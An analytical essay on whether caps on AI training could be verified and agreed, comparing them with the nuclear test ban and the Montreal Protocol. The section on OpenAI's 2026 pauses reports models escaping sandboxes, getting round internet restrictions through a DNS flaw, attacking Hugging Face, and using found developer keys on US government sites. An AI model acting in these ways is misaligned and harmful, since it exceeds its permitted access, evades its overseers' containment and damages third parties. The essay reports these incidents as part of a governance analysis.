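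Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using these records along with news reports and social media posts, especially if inspectors can visit the suspected site. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff are probably the most useful addition, because a person can report what a cluster is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates these sources as highly feasible within a year. They work less well for small projects, which employ fewer people who might talk.

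Concealment would weaken most of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide a site with 100,000 H100s, but they do not rule it out.

Public tracking has improved quickly. By September 2026 Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15 percent in the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used. But most of the listed sites are in the United States, where companies file permits and often publicise their projects, so finding them is limited evidence that outsiders could find sites a government wants to keep secret.

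### Telling training from inference

A nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves or radioactive debris, so the evidence comes from the forbidden act itself. A data centre, by contrast, gives off heat whatever its chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one or run scientific simulations, and a large site may do all of these at once for different users. A satellite image can therefore show that a country is able to carry out a large training run, but not whether it is doing so.

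Training and inference produce different traffic on a data center's internal network. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. For inference, small groups of chips can each run their own copy of the model and send out little more than text. Inspectors with access to the network could measure this traffic.

Electricity use might also help distinguish training from inference, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably disguise it unless inspectors had temporary access to the code. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it includes inference, which the model runs when it attempts tasks.

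Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit the site to check the connections, but they would not have to see any code.

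Inspectors could also account for the chips' time. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. They could then rule out a violation if

unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second × efficiency < threshold.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on H100s at 50 percent efficiency. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of them to rule out one secret run of that size. At a site as large as Colossus 2, they would have to account for 99.8 percent.

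The table compares the main kinds of evidence for nuclear tests and training runs.

| Evidence | Range | Timing | What it can identify | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves from a test | Worldwide above roughly 500 tons | Minutes after the test | An explosion, but not whether it was nuclear | None |
| Radioactive debris from a test | Often thousands of kilometres | Days or weeks after | A nuclear explosion | None |
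| Satellite images of data centres | Worldwide above about 10 megawatts | Months or years before a run | Computing capacity, but not its use | None |
| Chip sales | Worldwide, through a few manufacturers | Usually before a run | Who owns the capacity | Suppliers' records, some of them public |
| Human sources | Wherever someone is willing to talk | Before, during or after | Possibly the run itself | None, though interviews need permission |
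| Usage records and reruns | Declared sites only | During or after | Training runs, if the records are complete | Inspectors and data |
| Hardware that reports its own use | Only chips fitted with it | During a run | Possibly training runs | Devices in or beside the chips |

The evidence about AI that outsiders can collect without access mostly comes earlier than the equivalent nuclear evidence, which is an advantage, but they can identify much less from it. Without the other government's cooperation, only human sources might reveal a forbidden training run, and nobody can count on having one in the right place.

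### How much inspectors would learn

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley uses, compare technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. This helps explain why the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described is much worse for some technologies than for others.

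Missile silos are easy to recognize and have one purpose, so satellites were enough to check the limits on launchers. Plants that make nuclear fuel can also make bomb material, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's military and industry, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons, and they expect the same for AI.

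Daley is less pessimistic about large training clusters, because they need so much power, cooling and specialised equipment. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast concerns limits on military AI, whereas an agreement on the size of training runs would cover every large run, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was military or civilian. They would still have to distinguish training from inference, and the same data centre might serve both a company's customers and an intelligence agency.

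Nuclear tests posed less of a problem. An explosion to dig a canal looks much like a weapons test, but few people depended on such explosions, so the 1963 treaty could treat both alike.

Different uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. Vaynman and Volpe argue that in 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets were too similar for the Americans to monitor a missile freeze without inspectors. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still used open launch sites. This made SALT I easier to agree on, regardless of any improvement in satellites. Slowing the connections between groups of chips, or making chips that can only do inference, would be an attempt to create a similar difference on purpose.

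Even narrow checks could reveal more than governments intended. Daley warns that a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's data centres are. A government that feared this would restrict what it reported. The other side would then be less certain and ask for more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools for analysing the reports could speed up this cycle, because they would help both inspectors and spies.

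### When detection comes too late

Detecting a nuclear test after it has happened is often soon enough, because the violator still has to build the weapons. In the meantime, other governments can resume their own tests or impose sanctions. A government that expects to be caught within minutes and punished before it gains much has good reason not to test.

A secret training run may be over before anyone detects it. Closing the data centre would then achieve little, because the developer could already have copied the weights elsewhere. Daley writes that detection this late provides "information, not a warning". The prospect of being detected afterwards could still deter a government if it expected severe enough punishment, or if others could soon train an equally good model. It would deter much less if the government expected the new model to give it a lasting lead.

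The long construction times give outsiders warning only of capacity that has not been built yet. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run, it could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. A satellite might photograph the site two or three times in that period, and the images would look the same as those from the week before. A run of that size would take nearly five months at Horinger, which would leave more time to discover it, but satellite images still would not show what the chips were doing.

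An agreement like Daley's would therefore need monitoring during training. Daley proposes continuous reports from the hardware, a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and penalties such as tighter inspections or loss of market access. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, since they could not spend months arguing about it.

### How ready the methods are

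Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin some of this work almost immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. But in late 2024 they estimated that most of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research. They also point out that inspectors can often use simpler devices if they are allowed to see more.

The most promising devices would sit next to existing chips and check what the chips were doing without revealing it to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Experts disagree about whether such hardware could work between rival governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total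 impossibility". The monitored government would have physical control of the devices, so they would have to withstand tampering by its best engineers.

Simpler devices could come sooner but would reveal less. Tamper-detecting meters could report how much power chips used and how much data they exchanged, but not what they were computing. Some recent chips can already run a test on a secret model and release only the result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every government. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together.

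Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites that inspectors already know about. They consider the proposed combination of inspectors, cameras, measuring devices and reruns technically sufficient, because the authorities could switch off the power if doubts remained. But they did not assess whether governments or companies would accept this, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

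Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked at which of the IAEA's methods could work for AI. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies are rated medium, and inventories of hardware in data centres low, since no international body has the power to demand the inventories. Scher and Thiergart are probably right that inspectors are already able to count chips, but somebody would first have to give them the authority.

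The nuclear record gives some grounds for starting with an imperfect monitoring system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for monitoring nuclear tests, arsenals and the spread of weapons. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then gave inspectors more powers. Baker thinks AI monitoring could become about as manageable as nuclear monitoring if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips. But strengthening a system after a failure is riskier if the failure lets somebody finish training a dangerous model and copy it.

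Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for seismology. That effort took two decades, and Daley thinks AI is changing too fast to take that long again. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial exercises.

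## The commercial value and public harms of AI training

Even perfect monitoring would not persuade a company to accept a limit that it expected to ruin its business. The superpowers could accept the 1963 treaty partly because it did them little military harm, and the protests over fallout gave them a reason to want it. AI companies depend on training runs much more than the superpowers depended on the tests it banned, and outsiders can see much less harm from training than from fallout. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives a little evidence on both points.

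### What OpenAI paused

The first pause followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was running it. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules.

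On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. Under its new rules, staff must pause a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

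OpenAI also delayed Astra itself, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. The delay was short, and the model was on sale by 11 September.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An AI agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, with internet access blocked (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)).

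An 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, put the decision to pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. The company may have stopped several days before it told the public. Outsiders could not easily have checked either date.

### What the pauses cost

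OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The price of the equipment allows a rough estimate of what idle chips would cost. Epoch AI puts a large data centre at about $29 billion per gigawatt. If everything in it lasted five years, each gigawatt would lose

$29 billion / (5 × 365) ≈ $16 million

of its value a day. Leaving a gigawatt idle would then cost about $220 million over two weeks and $175 million over 11 days.

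OpenAI probably lost less than this per gigawatt, because it could put many of the chips to other work. In September, customers were using Astra so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips not training a new model could at least partly relieve that shortage.

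The monitoring that OpenAI added may cost more than the pauses did. The company estimated that it takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, the share left for the work itself is

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 percent.

The company loses a sixth of the computing on the jobs it monitors. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping those jobs for two months. The monitoring does not cover everything, and the loss varies a lot from job to job.

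It is harder to put a dollar value on time lost to competitors. In late November OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Some of its rivals had not slowed down. Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, 2026).

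Still, the two pauses totaled only 25 days. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so 25 days would have used up roughly an eighth of that lead even if all American work had stopped. A few weeks could matter more against OpenAI's American rivals, which are closer behind.

Some observers suspected OpenAI of motives other than safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, cited safety when he said in September that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, thinks mounting losses, the cost of data centres and unstable valuations also played a part. That may be true of the share sale, but the incidents behind the pauses were real enough for OpenAI to warn federal agencies. The shortage of chips cannot explain the first pause either, because the shortage came from customers using a model that OpenAI had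 not yet released at the time.

The pauses therefore suggest that a leading company can tolerate stopping some training for a few weeks to fix a security problem. They are much weaker evidence that it could tolerate a training cap, which might last for years. The superpowers' testing moratorium lasted almost three years, but neither government had customers waiting for new weapons.

### Nuclear tests had no customers

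The government paid for nuclear tests and was the only buyer of the results, since only a government could use them. President Eisenhower could therefore decide to stop testing without taking away anybody's main product, although the laboratories wanted to continue and had influential supporters in Congress and the Pentagon.

AI companies pay for the training and sell the finished models. Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). At $29 billion per gigawatt, the 20.4 gigawatts of data centres on Epoch AI's list would have cost about $590 billion. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, although OpenAI has since put this off. Investors who buy those shares will presumably expect better models as well as more customers for the current ones.

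Some of this investment would keep its value under a cap, because companies could go on selling their existing models, and running those models also takes many chips. But a strict training cap would deliberately block the main way AI companies improve their products, whereas the 1963 treaty let governments keep improving their weapons.

Nuclear explosions once seemed to have a commercial future. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, which aimed to use them to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from dense rock. The commission carried out 27 explosions for the project between 1961 and 1973. One of them, the 104-kiloton Sedan test of 1962, threw out about 12 million tons of earth in Nevada and sent fallout across several states. Gas companies helped pay for three others, but the gas was radioactive and nobody sold it.

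Plowshare never earned any money, but it complicated the test ban talks. In 1959 the Americans wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. Because a device for digging a canal can also test a weapon design, the Soviets asked to see inside the devices, which would have revealed American bomb designs. Negotiators dropped the exception in 1963. In 1976 the two governments signed a separate treaty to keep peaceful explosions from being used to evade their 150-kiloton limit. China pressed for an exception again in the 1990s and gave up only in June 1996, three months before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature.

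Commercial interests will probably make limits on AI training harder to negotiate than Plowshare made limits on nuclear testing. Plowshare's commercial uses were still only hoped for, and negotiators could drop it with little loss because no industry depended on it. AI companies already have customers. They would ask for exceptions for medicine, science and ordinary business software, and many of those customers would agree with them.

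### Looking for an AI counterpart to fallout

Fallout was politically powerful because it came from the test itself and reached people who had not agreed to it. Scientists could also measure it in milk and teeth. Most of the harms people associate with AI lack at least one of these features.

Data centres do harm some of their neighbours. Campaigners sued over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's computers, and Hetzscholdt lists a backlash against data centres among the pressures on OpenAI. But turbine exhaust is more like the pollution at the Hanford plutonium works than like fallout, since most of the harm stays near the site. The turbines would also burn the same gas if the chips were used only to answer customers' questions, so a training cap might not help the neighbours at all, though cleaner power would.

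Other harms come later, when somebody uses a finished model to commit fraud or break into a computer. The public can see the damage, but the obvious response is to restrict the model's use or release rather than its training. The company may have finished training the model a year earlier, and the person who misused it may live in another country. Klyman and Piliero add that once a company has released a model openly, it can do very little to stop the model from spreading.

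The closest match to the public harm from nuclear tests is a model that acts outside its limits while a company is still developing it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, just as the crew of the Lucky Dragon had not agreed to take part in the Bravo test, though the injuries are hardly comparable. Condon describes other incidents from that summer, not necessarily during training, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys and used them to collect public data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online.

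It can also be hard to establish whose model was responsible. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI, said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into the Education Department's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Radioactive debris usually points to the country that carried out a test, but traces on a web server may not be enough to identify whose model left them unless the company opens its own records.

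OpenAI responded to these incidents by cutting training off from the internet and then resuming it. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxes as the safeguard for the research stage. This containment is much like moving nuclear tests underground. If it succeeds, the public will have less to object to, and companies will keep making more capable models.

Containing a model may be harder than containing debris from a nuclear test, because a model that is good at hacking can look for a way out. In August, OpenAI said it was adding controls so that one compromised job could not reach the internet by itself. About a month later, models got out through a flaw in how the company handled DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses (Radar Digital). In August, OpenAI had not finished moving its work to the new environments, so the flaw may have been in the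 older ones.

A much worse escape could change public opinion quickly. Klyman and Piliero call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. But the first response to Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan, failed, and the test ban came 18 years after the bombing, when fallout had given people a continuing reason to complain about tests in particular. A single AI disaster would probably lead to limits on whatever had caused it, so if the cause was a released model, governments might leave training alone.

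### Public opinion and the employees' letter

Finke thinks, based on surveys from 2023 and 2025, that the public in the United States and Britain would plausibly support limits on AI, but notes that there is little data from most other countries. Agreeing with a limit in a survey doesn't show that people would give up anything for it or base their vote on it, and Adlai Stevenson's call for a nuclear test ban did not win him the 1956 presidential election.

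Unusually, some of the pressure for limits on AI comes from the people who build it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". 1,386 of them had signed by September, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

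The scientists who signed Linus Pauling's petition in 1958 wanted governments to stop testing nuclear weapons. The AI employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, and did not say when anyone should use them. This probably made their statement easier to sign, particularly for executives.

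Some of the signers were in charge of AI training, so their warning is hard to dismiss as ignorance. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, they said that the work they oversaw might become dangerous. But they worried mainly about future systems that people cannot control. That worry resembles the fear of nuclear war more than the fear of fallout, and the fear of nuclear war had not been enough to get a treaty on stockpiles.

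### Whether companies would accept a shared limit

The employees also explained why their companies might support a limit that none would adopt alone. They wrote that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, however, OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training.

OpenAI has since asked for shared limits several times. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported one such appeal on 9 September, and two days later Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.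 Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it, so nobody can yet say how much OpenAI would have to give up.

Companies, like governments, can propose limits that they expect others to refuse. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a useful check on whether companies' support for limits can be sincere, because the producers eventually supported the controls and then had to comply with them.

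The chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the need for controls. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while much of Europe kept using them, so American producers had already faced a rule that their competitors had not.

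In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont and the main American industry group supported an international limit on CFCs. They were willing to restrain the growth of production but not to stop production. The Montreal Protocol went further, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont promised to stop making them.

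The Montreal Protocol supports the argument that companies can accept a limit if it also binds their rivals. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it harder for producers there to take over the market. AI companies would want similar protection, perhaps through controls on chips or on access to customers.

But DuPont had much less to lose than leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on their models for most of their business. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and it could expect to sell more expensive substitutes to the same customers. Switching refrigerators to another gas also solved the ozone problem, whereas a company that reached the same dangerous capability with less compute would get around the cap without reducing the danger.

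AI companies would also have an interest in loosening the rules over time. DuPont, by contrast, could profit from a faster end to CFCs once it had substitutes to sell, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly. Finke expects that organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI would work hard to meet whatever conditions allowed a higher cap, regardless of what those conditions were for. They would have a reason to make even unsafe models look safe on the agreed tests.

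The American government was already pressing for international controls on CFCs when the producers began to support them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown in AI, but President Trump was not. He agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

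## Who would gain from a cap on AI training

President Trump opposed a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Some critics suspected that AI companies wanted a slowdown to protect their own leads. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

A cap on training could protect leading companies from start-ups or leading countries from the rest, but not necessarily both. For example, if it kept American companies from advancing, it might help their Chinese competitors.

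### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his first plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two for safety research.

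The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the United States could do this without losing its lead, and he wanted to keep the export controls on China.

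On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The government could also block a release or an internal training run. In September Amodei had suggested limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but Parekh reports that he now prefers to block models that become too capable for their safeguards. His plan is therefore not a training cap, although blocking a company's training run would affect it in much the same way.

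*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. At the end of that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November other leaders also called for limits, but mostly different ones. OpenAI's proposal, published the same day as Amodei's, gave the government no role. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

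Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if sustained, and that the 60-to-90-day version would delay it by about two months. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, which Lifland thinks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

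Anthropic has also asked Congress for less than Amodei's essays propose. A draft bill it circulated in the autumn left out the pacing ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the ideas were too new to put into legal language. That may be true, since the September essay was only weeks old, but so far the company has given up very little under its own plan.

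### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until March and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business that makes many small custom models can't.

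Whether small companies would pay these costs depends on the size of training run at which the rules begin. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Rules that began at that size would exempt nearly all start-ups. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would cost about $560,000, which many start-ups could afford.

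Most custom models would fall far below even that ceiling. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about a twenty-fourth of the amount at which the draft would require permission.

But an exemption for small models would leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule based on capability might have to cover some of these models, and then Sacks's point about costs would be valid.

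Lawfare noted in an analysis of an earlier essay that Amodei repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies behind the frontier. His positions on state laws and liability are better evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking capture would normally want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and does not want compliance to shield companies from liability, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

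*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes an alternative that Sacks had offered in September. He wrote that if the two companies were worried, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process in place of product liability.

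Companies that followed this advice might break antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei had said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for that reason. Liability has limits too, because a company whose model did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might be unable to pay, and a start-up certainly would be.

Anthropic's commercial interest is still a good reason not to let it write the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems a better response to the risk of regulatory capture than having no rules.

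### How a cap could protect the leading companies

Who would gain depends a lot on how strict the cap is. If governments set it at the size of the largest run so far, a newcomer with enough money could still match that run, but could not overtake the leaders by doing a bigger one. That strategy has worked before. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had carried out the largest known training run.

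The leaders would also keep their customers, their unpublished methods and most of their chips. In Dean and Larsen's example of limiting capabilities research, the share of computing left to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The leaders might therefore sell more of their existing products while the limit held back new ones.

A cap set well below today's largest runs would be more unfair to newcomers. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep using models they had already trained with up to a thousand times the computing power the new limit allows, while nobody else could legally train an equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar divide between states that already had nuclear weapons and those that did not.

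Capability limits raise a different problem for developers who publish their models' weights. These developers cannot monitor users or add safeguards after release, as companies that keep their weights private can, so a rule requiring strong safeguards above some level of capability might amount to a ban on publishing. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their weights, and start-ups everywhere build on them. Such a rule could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety.

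### How long a follower would need

Against all this, a leader that stands still is easier to catch. Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's training compute and never gets more, but better algorithms let it do *g* times as much each year with the same compute. If the leader's best model stays as it is, the follower matches it after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *g* years.

*t* is about 4.2 years at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, and would be 6.6 years at a twofold gain.

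A cap on compute, however, does not stop the leader from improving, because the leader can use better algorithms too. If both improve their algorithms at the same rate, a follower that stays at a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in 4.2 years, but by then the leader is well beyond it. The follower can close the gap only by improving its algorithms faster or by getting more chips.

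The table compares several cases. In those where the follower's compute grows, it grows fivefold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI says frontier training runs have grown.

| Leader | Follower, starting with a hundredth of the compute | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model | Threefold better algorithms each year, same compute | 4.2 years |
| Keeps the same model | Threefold better algorithms and fivefold more compute each year | 1.7 years |
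| Capped compute, threefold better algorithms each year | Threefold better algorithms each year, same compute | Never |
| Capped compute, threefold better algorithms each year | Threefold better algorithms and fivefold more compute each year, up to the cap | 2.9 years |

A limit on capability, such as the one Amodei prefers, is closer to the cases where the leader keeps the same model, at least until its safeguards improve. So it would be better for followers than a limit on compute, provided they could also afford the safeguards.

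The threefold figure measures the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The price of using such a model has fallen faster, but that price also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. A steep fall in it therefore does not mean that a follower can train a frontier model that much more cheaply.

A small developer may also gain less than threefold, because the most important past improvements favoured large runs and the leading companies no longer publish most of their methods. But a follower can train on the outputs of a leader's model, and may employ people who used to work for the leader. These shortcuts mainly help a follower get close to the leader and hardly help it move ahead.

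### The gap between the United States and China

China is much further behind the United States in chips than in models. Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, which suggests a close race. But in January Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Epoch AI could attribute only about 5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips to China.

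Chinese developers therefore seem to get a lot out of the chips they have, with some help from American research and from training on the outputs of American models. A seven-month gap is also smaller than it sounds when measured in compute. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the two together are worth a factor of 15 a year. Seven months is then worth

15^(7/12) ≈ 5.

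If American companies stopped at their present level and Chinese companies kept up that pace, China would catch up in seven months. If China's training runs could not grow, China would need about 17 months to catch up through better algorithms alone.

If the United States slowed down alone, it could therefore lose its lead. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. That is five months longer than the American lead. Leavy (2026) called Anthropic's September plan a gift to China in the headline of an article for the website UnHerd.

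The American lead would probably shrink by less than the full delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it would fade as Chinese companies caught up and had less to copy.

Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to hold China back, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security. But Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement from several well-resourced developers in more than one country,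 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

China has little reason to accept a limit that combines a cap with the present export controls. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The fissile cutoff had much the same problem with the Soviet Union. But if neither country may do a run above 10²⁷ FLOP, the American advantage in chips matters less for training, because China can reach the cap with fewer chips by taking longer. The United States could still run more copies of its models, do more experiments and serve more customers.

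### What other governments have said

China has asked for human control of AI and for equal access to it, often in the same document. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, said that every country has an equal right to develop it, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep others from doing so. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

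China could support a cap on terms that suit it without contradicting these statements. The statements also serve its interests, since American export controls are the most obvious example of what it opposes.

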